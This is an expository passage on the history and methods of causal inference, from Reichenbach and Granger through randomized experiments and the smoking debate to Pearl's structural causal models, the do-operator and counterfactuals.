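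The screening event has to come no later than the cause, because intermediate steps also screen off a cause from its effect. Unprotected sex can cause AIDS by causing HIV infection. Among people who already have HIV, how they caught it makes no difference to their chance of developing AIDS, but we still want to call unprotected sex a cause.

Reichenbach also proposed a common-cause principle. If two events occur together more often than they would by chance and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. This cause makes each event more likely, and the two events are independent both when it is present and when it is absent. In the example, the barometer falls and a storm follows on 11.6% of days. If the two were unrelated, this would happen on only 3.7% of days. Air pressure, their common cause, explains the whole difference.

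The principle is a useful guide when looking for causes, but it seems too strong as a law. Pearl and Mackenzie mention a correlation of 0.95 that Yule found between England's death rate and the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England. Both were falling over the same years, for what seem to be separate reasons. If we counted some broad social change as their common cause, almost any two trends would have one, and the principle would tell us very little. Quantum mechanics is a harder case for the principle, because measurements on entangled particles show correlations that, under fairly weak assumptions, no common cause of Reichenbach's kind could produce.

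In 1970 Patrick Suppes independently gave a definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as equivalent to Reichenbach's. Suppes called C a prima facie cause of E if C comes before E and P(E | C) is greater than P(E). A prima facie cause is spurious if, given some earlier event, C does not change the probability of E. The falling barometer is a prima facie cause of a storm because it raises the chance of one from 16% to 50%, but it is spurious because, given the earlier drop in pressure, it does not change that chance.

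These definitions rule out false causes but can miss real ones, because they require a cause to raise the probability of its effect in the population as a whole. Open surgery for kidney stones had the lower success rate overall, despite doing better for both sizes of stone, so by Suppes's definition it was not a prima facie cause of success. Looking for an earlier event that screens off the treatment can't correct this, because that test only removes candidate causes.

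### Cartwright's repair

Nancy Cartwright offered a solution in 1979, in the paper that begins with the insurance letter. On her definition, C causes E if C raises the probability of E in every background context. A context specifies which other factors that cause or prevent E are present, excluding any that C itself brings about. With ten such factors, there can be up to 1,024 contexts.

The rule gives the right answer in all three cases. If stone size is the only other factor that matters, the contexts are small stones and large stones. Surgery raises the success rate in both, so it counts as a cause of success. If the columns instead record blood pressure after the operation, the treatment affects blood pressure, so we do not hold it fixed and we use the overall comparison. The barometer reading does not change the probability of a storm on low-pressure days or on other days, so it does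 not count as a cause of storms.

To apply Cartwright's rule, we have to know what else causes success and whether the treatment influences any of those things, so the rule defines "cause" in terms of other causes. Cartwright accepted this because she was arguing that causal laws can't be reduced to probabilities, and Twardy and Korb consider her rebuttal of that reduction clear. Her rule can still be useful. A surgeon who already knows that stone size affects success can use it to find out whether the operation does too. But because the rule requires some causal knowledge to begin with, we must get our first causal knowledge some other way.

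Requiring the same result in every context is also stricter than ordinary usage, since a drug that cured almost everyone but harmed people with a rare gene would not count as a cause of recovery. Twardy and Korb also argue that agreement between contexts is no substitute for homogeneous contexts, which can't be divided further by any relevant factor. Patients with small stones, for example, may still differ in ways that affect their chances. One could instead average over the contexts, as Pearl's formula for the kidney stones does, but would then have to choose a population to average over.

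### Granger's test

Clive Granger wanted a definition that people could apply to ordinary economic data, which usually come as series of dated figures. In a 1969 *Econometrica* paper, he took up an idea from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. One series, X, causes another, Y, if predictions of Y's next value have a smaller error variance when they use all the information available so far than when they leave out the past of X.

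Nobody has all the information in the universe, so in practice researchers compare two regressions. One predicts Y from its own past values, and the other adds the past values of X. If the errors shrink by more than chance would explain, economists say that X "Granger-causes" Y.

In 1988 Walter Thurman and Mark Fisher used this test to find out whether the chicken or the egg came first. In annual American figures from 1930 to 1983, they found that past egg production helped to predict the number of chickens, but past numbers of chickens did not help to predict egg production. They concluded that the egg came first. The paper was a joke, but it used the standard procedure. Chickens obviously do cause eggs, so the result means only that earlier chicken counts add nothing detectable to a forecast of egg production that already uses earlier egg production.

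A hidden common cause can produce a false positive. Suppose the air pressure changes at random from hour to hour, a barometer shows each change an hour late, and the wind responds two hours late, with an equal amount of random variation of its own. The wind's past doesn't help predict the wind, but adding the barometer halves the variance of the prediction errors, so the barometer Granger-causes the wind. If we also had a direct record of the pressure, the barometer would add nothing. Granger's full definition avoids the false positive because "all the information" includes the pressure, but the two regressions leave it out. Granger warned in the same paper that a missing series could make causation appear where there was none.

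In 1972 Christopher Sims reported that the American money supply helped predict national income, but income did not help predict the money supply. This seemed to support economists who thought money drove the economy. But in 1980 he found that most of money's usefulness in predicting postwar industrial output disappeared once he added a short-term interest rate to the analysis.

Anticipation is a problem even when no series is missing from the records. If investors learn that a company will pay a larger dividend next year, they bid up its share price now. The price rises first and improves the forecast of the dividend, so it Granger-causes the dividend, even though the prospect of the dividend raised the price. Pushing the price up by buying shares would not increase the dividend. Reichenbach and Suppes also relied on causes coming first, and here the order of the recorded events suggests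 the wrong direction of causation.

The test can also miss real causes. A perfect thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature whatever the weather. Past temperatures then predict future ones exactly, so records of the heating can't improve the forecast, even though the room would go cold without the heating.

In his 2003 Nobel lecture, Granger recalled that critics had told him this was not true causation, but that nobody replied when he asked what true causation was. He also admitted that "many ridiculous papers appeared". The test remains popular, and a 2022 review by Ali Shojaie and Emily Fox described uses in finance, genomics and neuroscience, as well as a continuing argument about whether it justifies causal conclusions. Newer versions can handle many series at once and nonlinear relationships, but they help with a common cause only if someone has recorded it. Whether the test finds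 true causes may not matter to a central bank that only wants to predict recessions early.

### Moving the needle by hand

Wright could have drawn arrows from the air pressure to the barometer and to the storm, with none from the barometer to the storm. The diagram would then show that pushing the barometer's needle down by hand would not bring on bad weather. He saw that causal knowledge needs its own notation, which can then be combined with data. But his rules were for calculating correlations in an undisturbed system, and they worked only for linear relationships.

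Reichenbach and Suppes explained how an association can disappear once we know about an earlier event, and Cartwright worked out which other causes to hold fixed. None of their accounts assumed linear relationships. But P(storm | the needle falls) is the probability of a storm when a barometer's needle falls in the usual way, not when somebody pushes it. Granger's test requires less prior knowledge than Wright's diagrams and is much easier to apply, but it measures how well the barometer predicts the weather when nobody interferes with it. Once people start pushing the needle, the old records are no longer a guide to what a low reading means. Predicting what would happen then requires a general way to represent the push and calculate its consequences.

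## Randomized experiments and potential outcomes

In the 1920s, agricultural researchers were already studying causes by intervening. They chose which plots got a fertilizer and then weighed the crop, so they didn't have to infer the fertilizer's effect from records of what farmers usually do. By 1935, experimenters had a procedure for measuring causal effects, the randomized experiment, and a notation for those effects, potential outcomes. A general theory of causation didn't win wide support for another half-century.

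### Neyman's urns

The notation comes from a 1923 paper in Polish by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, part of which appeared in English as *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, 1990). Neyman imagined comparing several varieties of a crop on a field divided into equal plots. Each plot has a "potential yield" for each variety, the amount that variety would produce if sown there. The true yield of a variety is the average of its potential yields across the field. With two varieties and 20 plots there are 40 potential yields, but the experimenter observes only 20, one per plot.

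Neyman then pictured an urn for each variety, containing one ball per plot with the plot's potential yield written on it. Drawing a ball from one urn removes the balls for the same plot from the other urns, because a plot can grow only one variety at a time. He proved that, averaged over all possible draws, the difference between the mean yields drawn from two urns equals the difference between the varieties' true mean yields.

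He also calculated how much the difference varies from one draw to another. This variation depends on how closely the two varieties' yields are correlated across the plots, which nobody can estimate directly because each plot gives a yield for only one variety. Neyman advised assuming a perfect correlation, which may exaggerate the uncertainty but will not understate it.

### Four patients

The same notation works for patients and drugs. A patient's potential outcomes are Y(1), the outcome they would have with the treatment, and Y(0), the outcome they would have without it. The effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average effect is the mean of these differences over the group. Since each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't, we observe only one of their potential outcomes.

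Connecting potential outcomes to data takes two assumptions. Consistency means that a treated patient's observed outcome is their Y(1), and an untreated patient's is their Y(0). It fails if "treated" covers two doses that work differently, because then Y(1) is not a single number. No interference means that a patient's outcome doesn't depend on who else gets the treatment. It fails for vaccines, because an unvaccinated person is safer among vaccinated neighbours. In *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, Ibeling and Icard (2023) suggest reading such assumptions as conditions on a good choice of variables. If the dose matters, for example, we can give each dose its own potential outcome.

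Suppose there are four patients, and a higher score means better health:

| | Y(0) | Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mild patients, each | 7 | 9 | +2 |
| Two severe patients, each | 1 | 3 | +2 |

The drug helps everybody by 2 points. But if doctors give it only to the severe patients, the treated patients score 3 and the untreated ones score 7, so the comparison gives −4. We can split that figure into two parts:

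−4 = 2 + (1 − 7)

The 2 is the drug's effect on the people who took it. The bracketed term is the difference there would have been between the two groups if nobody had taken the drug, and it exactly measures the confounding in this comparison.

Now suppose the doctors choose two of the four patients by lottery. There are six possible results of the draw:

| Who gets the drug | Treated average | Untreated average | Difference |
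|---|---|---|---|
| Both mild patients | 9 | 1 | +8 |
| Both severe patients | 3 | 7 | −4 |
| One of each (four ways) | 6 | 4 | +2 |

The average difference is (8 − 4 + 4 × 2) / 6 = +2, which is the true effect. The lottery doesn't depend on severity, so the mild patients are as likely to make the drug look better than it is as to make it look worse.

A real trial uses only one of the six possible draws. One time in six, the lottery picks both severe patients and the trial gives −4, the same result as when the doctors chose. Randomization removes confounding on average over the possible draws, but a particular draw can still be badly unbalanced.

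Larger trials make this much less likely. The standard deviation of the result is about 3.5 points with four patients and about 0.6 with 100 patients, half of them mild. In the larger trial, a result of −4 would require the lottery to put all 50 severe patients in the treated group, which has a chance of about 1 in 10²⁹. Doctors who know how ill their patients are can do even better. With four patients, they can randomly choose one mild and one severe patient to treat, which gives +2 every time. They still need the lottery to deal with differences they haven't measured.

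Even a huge trial can measure a drug's average effect without showing whether the drug helped everyone or harmed half the patients. Imagine a different drug that lowers mild patients' outcomes from 7 to 3 and raises severe patients' outcomes from 1 to 9. Its average effect is also +2. If nobody recorded severity, the results would look the same for both drugs, with treated patients split between 3 and 9 and untreated patients split between 1 and 7. For the same reason, Neyman had to assume a correlation instead of estimating it.

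### Fisher's case for the lottery

Neyman's urns were a mathematical model, but Ronald Fisher argued that experimenters should physically draw lots, most influentially in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925) and *The Design of Experiments* (1935). His *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958) summarizes the reasons. One is that people are bad at choosing at random. If asked to think of a playing card, they favour red cards and odd numbers, and "the Queen of Diamonds is a hot favorite". Agricultural researchers therefore used packs of cards or printed tables of random numbers to assign treatments to plots.

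The more important reason to randomize is that it logically excludes two of the three possible explanations for a correlation. Fisher recalled Yule's observation that Britain had more divorces in years when it imported more apples. When A and B are correlated, A may cause B, B may cause A, or something else may cause both. But if the experimenter assigned A at random, only "the fall of the dice" caused A, so B didn't cause A and nothing else caused both. In Pearl's later terms, assigning treatment by coin toss is an intervention, because a patient's income, or whatever else usually decides who gets treated, has no effect on the coin.

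This argument assumes that the coin affects the outcome only through the treatment. If patients know which group they are in, hope could account for some of their improvement, which is one reason for giving the others a placebo. The result could also be due to chance, and Fisher used the lottery to calculate how often chance alone would produce a result like it. Suppose the four-patient trial treats the two mild patients and gives an estimate of +8. If the drug had no effect on anybody, each patient would have had the same score with or without it, so we can fill in all the missing outcomes and work out the result of every other draw. One of the six possible draws gives +8, one gives −8 and four give 0. A useless drug would therefore do this well one time in six, so the result is only weak evidence that the drug works.

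Fisher's calculation tests the hypothesis that the treatment makes no difference to any individual. Neyman wanted to test whether the average effect was zero, which could also be true if a drug helped some people and harmed others equally. They argued about this at a Royal Statistical Society meeting in 1935. According to *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences* (2014), Fisher came to Neyman's room a week later and demanded that he teach only from Fisher's books. When Neyman refused, Fisher promised to oppose him in everything and banged the door on his way out. *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) shows that statisticians are still discussing which hypothesis makes more sense in practice.

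### When doctors choose

Neyman had applied potential yields to experiments. Donald Rubin, a statistician at the Educational Testing Service, extended the idea to nonrandomized studies in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (Rubin, 1974). A patient has a Y(1) and a Y(0) regardless of who decides on the treatment, so the average effect is equally well defined when doctors choose. But it can be harder to estimate, because the doctors' choices may be related to the potential outcomes.

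Comparing similar patients, such as those with kidney stones of the same size, solves this if the doctors' choices among those patients were unrelated to how each would have fared. The data can't confirm that, because half of the potential outcomes are missing. The method also fails if the doctors treat every severe patient and no mild ones, as they first did in the four-patient example, because there are then no similar untreated patients to compare with the treated ones.

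An earlier version of the paper, *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Experimental and Observational Studies* (Rubin, 1972), recommends randomizing whenever possible. It also concludes that using carefully controlled data without randomization is "a reasonable and necessary procedure in many cases".

### Smoking and the hypothetical gene

Smoking was one of those cases. In the early 1950s the British researchers Austin Bradford Hill and Richard Doll compared about 1,500 lung-cancer patients with a similar number of other hospital patients. The cancer patients were more likely to smoke cigarettes, and those who smoked were more likely to smoke heavily. By 1958 nineteen investigations had reportedly reached the same result, but Fisher dismissed them as "mere repetitions of evidence of the same kind". To settle the matter, he said, researchers would have to ban a thousand teenagers from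 smoking and force another thousand to smoke at least thirty cigarettes a day, which nobody could do.

Fisher therefore thought other explanations were still open. Perhaps the slight inflammation that precedes lung cancer made people want to smoke. He considered it more likely that genes influenced both smoking and cancer, and he had some evidence that they affect smoking. *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions* (Schield, 1999) reports that twins had distinctly different smoking habits in 51% of fraternal pairs but only 24% of identical pairs. Fisher also pointed out that Doll and Hill had found fewer smokers who inhaled among the cancer patients than among the others, which is hard to explain if smoke causes the disease.

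In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues replied by calculating how strong the supposed gene would have to be. Suppose smoking is harmless. Let a be the risk of lung cancer for people with the gene and b the lower risk for people without it, and let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of smokers and non-smokers who have it. Smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk is then

R = [p₁a + (1 − p₁)b] / [p₀a + (1 − p₀)b]

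Fisher's explanation is strongest if b is zero, meaning that nobody without the gene gets lung cancer. Then a cancels out and R = p₁/p₀. Any larger b makes R smaller. If smokers have nine times the risk, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers, which is impossible if more than one in nine non-smokers has it. In practice b would be above zero, so p₁/p₀ would have to be more than nine. For example, if 45% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers had a gene that multiplied the risk by ten, smokers would have only about 3.5 times the risk of non-smokers.

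*Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) tightens the bound by combining the gene's association with smoking and its effect on cancer. In the data it uses, smokers had 10.73 times the cancer risk of nonsmokers. Even if the gene were 10.73 times as common among smokers and also multiplied the risk of cancer by 10.73, smoking would still have to multiply the risk by at least 1.91.

A study by Cuyler Hammond, published in 1964, supported Cornfield's figure of nine. It matched 36,975 heavy smokers with non-smokers of similar age, education, health and drinking habits. In 122 of the pairs, exactly one of the two men died of lung cancer. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) reports that the smoker died in 110 of these pairs and the non-smoker in 12, a ratio of 9.17. In *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, Zhang and Small (2026)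 calculate that the gene would still have to be about five times as common among smokers after allowing for sampling error. They add that geneticists have since found variants on chromosome 15 that influence both smoking and lung cancer, as Fisher had guessed. But at a given level of smoking, two copies multiply the odds of lung cancer by only about 1.7.

Cornfield's argument leaves open the possibility of a confounder. The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, quoted by Schield, says it shows only that a strong enough one is difficult to think of. The argument also may not have been what settled the dispute. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* attributes the rejection of Fisher's hypothesis mainly to trends over time, because lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades and a population's genes do not change that fast. Fisher objected that smoking had increased more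 among women while lung cancer had increased more among men. But women had taken up smoking later, and the disease takes decades to appear. The bound's lasting contribution was to make critics say how large their proposed confounder was, instead of just saying that one might exist.

### Did experiments fix the meaning of "causal effect"?

Fisher and Cornfield disagreed about whether smoking causes cancer, but there is no sign that they disagreed about what the claim meant. Fisher said that if his experiment on teenagers were possible, "there would be no difficulty". Pearl writes Fisher's genetic hypothesis as P(cancer | do(smoke)) = P(cancer), which predicts the result of that experiment. This is good evidence that the randomized experiment had given people a shared meaning for "causal effect", even when nobody could run one.

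It also provided a way to check later theories. A theory that gives the drug's effect on the four patients as −4 is wrong, however elegant its definitions. When Granger asked his critics what true causation was, an experimenter could have answered that the money supply affects income if setting it by lottery would change income on average. That answer isn't a complete theory of causation, but the result of Granger's test can contradict it.

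On the other hand, the experiment didn't define "no effect", so Neyman and Fisher could look at the same plots and the same lottery and still test different hypotheses. Experimenters could also follow the procedure without defining what they were measuring. *From urn models to box models* observes that most statistics textbooks still leave out potential outcomes. They usually derive their formulas for random samples from two infinite populations, then apply them to experiments without explaining why that should work. Neyman defined a true yield before he described the draw, and the definition doesn't depend on the draw, so it seems fairer to say that potential outcomes define the effect and the lottery provides a way to measure it.

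Some epidemiologists also object to letting experiments decide what counts as a cause. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* argues that a strict potential-outcomes view is too narrow, both as an account of causation and as a guide to evidence. The smoking case supports the point about evidence. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a group of American experts declared in 1957, without a trial and before Cornfield's bound, that smoking was a cause of lung cancer "beyond a reasonable doubt". The case gives less support to the point about what causation is, because their conclusion still implied that fewer people would get lung cancer if fewer people smoked.

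Experiments therefore established the average effect, in a particular group, of a treatment that somebody could at least imagine assigning. That is enough to answer the kidney-stone question and most of what doctors and farmers want to know. But it can't show whether a particular smoker would have escaped cancer by never smoking, because that depends on both potential outcomes of one person. A theory that answers such questions has to go beyond what a trial can check directly.

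## Structural causal models and the do-operator

Economists can rarely test a tax or a spending plan by assigning it at random, so they calculate its effects from a model of the economy. In 1943 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo explained how to do this. Over the next fifty years, other researchers turned his method into a general definition of intervention, with rules for deciding when observational data are enough to predict an intervention's effects.

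### Changing one equation

In Haavelmo's example, consumption depends on income, and income is the sum of consumption and private investment. A simplified version, with U standing for everything else that affects spending, is:

Consumption = 0.5 × Income + U

Income = Consumption + Investment

Suppose U and investment are independent and have the same variance. The best-fitting line through the records then has a slope of 0.75, so a year with an extra dollar of income has, on average, an extra 75 cents of consumption. The slope is steeper than the 0.5 in the equation because one person's spending is another's income, so a burst of spending raises income as well as consumption.

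Haavelmo explained the 0.5 by considering "not a problem of passive predictions, but a problem of government planning". Suppose the government adjusts its own spending to hold income at a chosen level. The equation for income changes to include government spending, but the equation for consumption stays the same. The 0.5 then means that if the government raises the chosen level by a dollar, consumption goes up by 50 cents.

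Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, traces all the current methods for predicting interventions to this idea, which took a long time to be understood. In 1992 the economist Arthur Goldberger and the statistician Nanny Wermuth both quoted Haavelmo but disagreed about what such a coefficient means. Goldberger said that it shows what would happen "if x were fixed", and Wermuth replied that it couldn't, because it doesn't match the slope in the data.

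Heckman and Pinto (2015), in *Causal Analysis After Haavelmo*, call Haavelmo's papers of 1943 and 1944 "the first rigorous treatment of causality". That seems too generous, since Neyman had defined causal effects in 1923. But Neyman's definition was for plots of land in an experiment, while Haavelmo showed how to calculate an effect from the equations of a system that nobody had experimented on.

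Wold and Strotz (1960), in *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, tried to define when a coefficient in a system of simultaneous equations has a causal meaning. According to Pearl, they also simplified Haavelmo's procedure. To represent fixing a price, they "wiped out" the equation that normally determines the price and put a constant in its place.

This operation depends on how we write the equations, as Pearl showed in the 1996 lecture with a pair of components, one that doubles its input and one that adds 1:

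Y = 2X

Z = Y + 1

Suppose Y = 2X and Z = Y + 1. To set Y to 0, we replace the equation for Y with Y = 0. Then Z is 1, and X stays as it was. But we can also rearrange the original equations as X = Y/2 and Y = Z − 1. If we now replace the equation for Y with Y = 0, X becomes 0 and Z stays as it was. The two versions have the same solutions when nobody intervenes, but they predict different effects of an intervention.

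A causal model must therefore specify which equation belongs to which variable. Each equation stands for a separate mechanism, with the effect on the left and its direct causes on the right. This gives the equations the direction from cause to effect that Russell could not find in the formulas of physics. Pearl suspects that economists lost interest in wiping out equations because the operation makes no sense without a diagram, and they didn't want to mix diagrams with their algebra.

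### Networks built for speed

Pearl arrived at the same operation from artificial intelligence. Around 1980, researchers were building expert systems by interviewing doctors or geologists and turning their answers into hundreds of rules. In *Engines of Evidence* (2016), Pearl recalls that the rules did not combine properly and that adding new ones meant undoing old ones. Probability theory would combine the evidence correctly, but the calculations looked hopeless. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion possible combinations, each with its own probability.

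Pearl's solution was the Bayesian network, a graph without loops. Each variable in it has a table of its probabilities given its parents, the variables with arrows pointing directly to it. If none of the thirty variables has more than three parents, 240 numbers are enough. A model of a car engine also became easier to maintain, because fitting a new fuel pump meant changing only the part of the network that described the pump.

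In *Questions and Answers*, Nilsson quotes Pearl on where the idea came from. In the late 1970s, Pearl read a paper by David Rumelhart arguing that people understand text by working both from the words to the meaning and from the expected meaning to the words. Pearl wanted a network that could reason in both directions, and found that conditional independence made the computation manageable.

Bayesian networks were developed for speed, but their arrows had a causal reading early on. Pearl says in an interview, "We believed we were doing statistics, not causation", but adds that he and his colleagues always drew the arrows from causes to effects and didn't dare state the causal assumptions explicitly. *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl, 1985) is somewhat more explicit than he recalls, since it already defines the arrows as "direct causal influences". There was still no rule for what happens to the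 network when somebody intervenes.

In 1991, the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines showed how to represent wiping out a variable's equation on a graph, by deleting the arrows that point into the variable. They included this in their 1993 book *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. Pearl combined it with other results in "Causal Diagrams for Empirical Research" (1995). *Biometrika*, the statistics journal that Karl Pearson had founded, published the paper after its editor, Philip Dawid, overruled the negative reviewers.

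### What a structural causal model contains

A structural causal model (SCM), as Ibeling and Icard formally define it, has four parts. The first two are background variables, whose causes the model leaves out, and model variables, which it explains. The third is a set of functions, one for each model variable, each giving that variable's value from its direct causes and some of the background variables. The fourth is a probability distribution over the background variables.

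For the kidney stones, we could let U₁, U₂ and U₃ be independent random numbers between 0 and 1:

- Size is small if U₁ is below 0.51, and otherwise large.
- Treatment is open surgery if U₂ is below 0.24 (for a small stone) or 0.77 (for a large one), and otherwise the keyhole method.
- The operation succeeds if U₃ is below the success rate for that size and treatment, such as 0.93 for a small stone and surgery.

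All the randomness in this model comes from the background variables U₁, U₂ and U₃. Once we know their values for a patient, the functions determine everything else. Drawing many sets of these values would reproduce the proportions in the original table.

The intervention do(Treatment = surgery) replaces the treatment function with the constant "surgery". The other two functions and the distribution of the background numbers stay the same. A patient's potential outcome under surgery is the result, success or failure, that the changed model gives for that patient's background numbers. Neyman and Rubin took potential outcomes as given, whereas here we can compute them from the functions.

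### The formula for an intervention

Often nobody knows the functions, but we can still calculate the effect of an intervention if we know the graph and have enough data. We start by multiplying out the joint probability one variable at a time, as with the kidney-stone counts:

P(size, treatment, success) = P(size) × P(treatment | size) × P(success | size, treatment)

In a larger graph we put causes before their effects and multiply in that order. The probability of each variable would normally depend on everything earlier in the list. But each variable is a function of its parents and its own background factor, so if the background factors are independent of one another, the earlier variables give no further information once we know the parents. Writing paᵢ for the values of the parents of variable i, we get the product that Pearl used in Bayesian networks:

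P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ)

Now suppose somebody sets X to x. The function for X becomes a constant, so its factor in the product becomes 1 if X equals x and 0 if it doesn't. All the other factors stay the same, because their functions and background distributions haven't changed. We therefore cross out one factor:

P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(x)) = the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over every variable except X

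This is the truncated factorization. It holds for combinations of values in which X equals x, and all other combinations have probability 0. The epidemiologist James Robins had derived an equivalent formula in 1986 from assumptions about potential outcomes, and Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines derived it again from graphs.

Crossing out a factor of the joint probability is the same as dividing by it. So when we set X to x, we divide the joint probability by P(x | the parents of X), whereas when we see that X equals x, we divide it by P(x). Of the 700 kidney patients, 81 had small stones, had surgery and did well. Among the half of patients who had surgery, the probability of having small stones and doing well is 81/700 ÷ 1/2 = 23%. If everybody had surgery, it would be 81/700 ÷ 87/357 = 47%, because only 87 of the 357 patients with small stones had surgery.

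### Chains, forks and colliders

The truncated factorization requires data on every variable in the graph, which researchers seldom have. To find out which variables they can do without, they need to know which ones carry information about each other. In Pearl's standard example, the season affects both how often it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, rain and the sprinkler each make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery.

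In a chain, such as sprinkler → wet → slippery, the outer variables are associated, but the association disappears once we know the middle one. If we know the pavement is wet, knowing whether the sprinkler was on doesn't help us predict whether the pavement is slippery.

A fork, such as sprinkler ← season → rain, behaves the same way. The sprinkler gives us information about rain because the season affects both, but it adds nothing once we know the season.

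In a collider, such as sprinkler → wet ← rain, two arrows meet at the middle variable, and the path instead carries no information until we learn about that variable. Suppose that in summer the sprinkler is on half the time and it rains on 10% of days, independently, and that nothing else wets the pavement. If the pavement is wet, the chance of rain rises to 18%. If we then notice that the sprinkler is off, it must have rained. Learning that the pavement is slippery also makes the sprinkler informative about rain, since slipperiness is evidence of wetness.

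These cases combine into a rule called d-separation, which already appears in Pearl's 1985 paper. A set of variables S blocks a path if the path includes a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S (descendants are the variables it influences, directly or indirectly). If S blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given S, whatever the functions in the model are.

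Researchers can use d-separation to test a graph. If the sprinkler and rain are still associated within a season, something in the graph is wrong. Blalock and Duncan did not have the rule when they brought path diagrams into sociology, so they could not read such predictions from their diagrams. Pearl calls d-separation "a gift of the Gods" because it links causal assumptions to what people can observe. But some graphs predict no independences. The kidney graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so no pattern in the three recorded columns could contradict it.

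### Which variables to adjust for

An association between treatment and outcome can come from the treatment's effect or from a "back-door" path, meaning one that starts with an arrow into the treatment. Pearl's back-door criterion, published in 1993, states when a set of variables Z is enough to remove the unwanted part. Z must contain no descendant of the treatment, and it must block every back-door path from treatment to outcome. If so, the effect of the treatment is

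P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z), added up over all values of z

The weights are the subgroups' shares of the whole population, not of the people who got the treatment.

In the kidney graph, the only back-door path is treatment ← size → success, and adjusting for size blocks it. With 51% small stones and 49% large ones, the calculation is:

Surgery: 0.51 × 81/87 + 0.49 × 192/263 = 83.3%

Keyhole: 0.51 × 234/270 + 0.49 × 55/80 = 77.9%

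The original rates were 78% for surgery and 83% for the keyhole method, so the two operations have almost exactly swapped rates. In the blood-pressure version, the back-door criterion rules out adjusting for blood pressure because it is a descendant of the treatment. There is also no back-door path to block, so the original rates stand. Lindley and Novick had found no statistical criterion for choosing between the tables. The back-door criterion makes the choice possible because it uses the arrows in the graph as well as the numbers.

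It also corrects a common rule of thumb, that researchers should adjust for any variable that comes before the treatment and is related to both treatment and outcome. Pearl has an abstract example that we can dress up as follows. Body weight affects whether people get a drug and how well they recover. Family income affects both weight and insurance, and insurance affects who gets the drug. A gene affects both weight and the heart, and the heart affects recovery. Weight is clearly a confounder, so we have to adjust for it. But it is also a collider between income and the gene, so adjusting for it opens a path:

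drug ← insurance ← income → weight ← gene → heart → recovery

Adjusting for weight alone would therefore give the wrong answer. We get the right answer if we also adjust for insurance, even if nobody has measured income, the gene or the condition of the heart. Under Cartwright's rule, we would have had to hold fixed every other cause of recovery.

### What the kidney answer assumes

The figure of 83.3% depends on several assumptions that are not in the table. Stone size must influence the choice of operation and not the reverse, which seems safe because the stones existed before the operation was chosen. There must also be no unrecorded confounder, such as the surgeon's experience, because adjusting for size would leave its back-door path open. In the SCM, this means that U₂ must be independent of U₃, which is much less certain.

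Changing who gets which operation must also leave the success rates within each stone size unchanged. Pearl compares this with a circuit, where an engineer can replace one gate without altering the others. The assumption may fail in a hospital. If every patient had open surgery, surgeons would get more practice but might also be overworked, and either could change the success rates. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar criticism in 1976 of models used to predict the effects of policies, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. Cartwright has since argued that such models are of little use for policy, since a policy may change many other things.

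Pearl replies that anyone who expects a side effect should include it in the description of the intervention. The question should then be what happens if hospitals switch to open surgery and overwork their surgeons, rather than if only the treatment changes. This is a fair defence of the do-operator as a definition, but it is less helpful to a hospital manager who doesn't know what the side effects will be. In practice, predicting them may be the harder problem.

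The formula also does not account for sampling error. The difference of 5.4 points between the operations has a standard error of about 3.4 points by the usual approximation, so chance could still explain it. Pearl describes his work as concerned with identification, which means finding out whether the data and the graph determine an answer at all, and he leaves estimation to ordinary statistics.

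### What would have happened

None of the calculations so far used the functions in the SCM, only the graph and the probabilities. Counterfactuals need the functions. Alexander Balke and Pearl published a way to compute them in 1994, which has three steps. Suppose the model is

Y = 2X + U

and we have observed a case in which X was 1 and Y was 5. What would Y have been if X had been 0?

1. Infer the background. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, U must be 3 in this case.
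2. Change the equation for X to X = 0.
3. Predict Y with the changed model and the inferred background: 2 × 0 + 3 = 3.

The counterfactual answer is 3 because we know something about this particular case and assume that changing X would not have changed its U. If we were instead predicting the effect of do(X = 0) on a new case, and U averages 0 in the population, the best prediction would be Y = 0.

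The evidence usually doesn't determine the background exactly, so the first step gives a probability distribution over its possible values. Suppose a patient with a small stone had surgery and recovered. In the SCM above, surgery succeeds for small stones if U₃ is below 0.931, and the keyhole method succeeds if it is below 0.867. Since the patient recovered, U₃ must have been below 0.931. The chance that it was also below 0.867 is 0.867/0.931, or 93%, so there was a 7% chance that the keyhole method would have failed.

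But we chose that function for convenience. Suppose the keyhole method instead succeeds for small stones when U₃ is above 0.133. Its success rate is still 86.7%, and every possible trial would give the same results as before. For the patient who recovered after surgery, however, the chance that the keyhole method would have failed is now 0.133/0.931, or 14%.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. The lowest is seeing, P(y | x), the next is doing, P(y | do(x)), and the highest is imagining, which covers questions such as whether a patient who had surgery and recovered would have recovered without the surgery. Researchers could answer questions at all three levels with a fully specified SCM, but they usually have data and no SCM, so they need to know which levels of question they can answer from the data.

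The kidney patients illustrate the difficulty at both steps. The counts alone were not enough to determine the effect of the operation, and even knowing the effects of both operations was not enough to determine the chance that the keyhole method would have failed for the patient who recovered.

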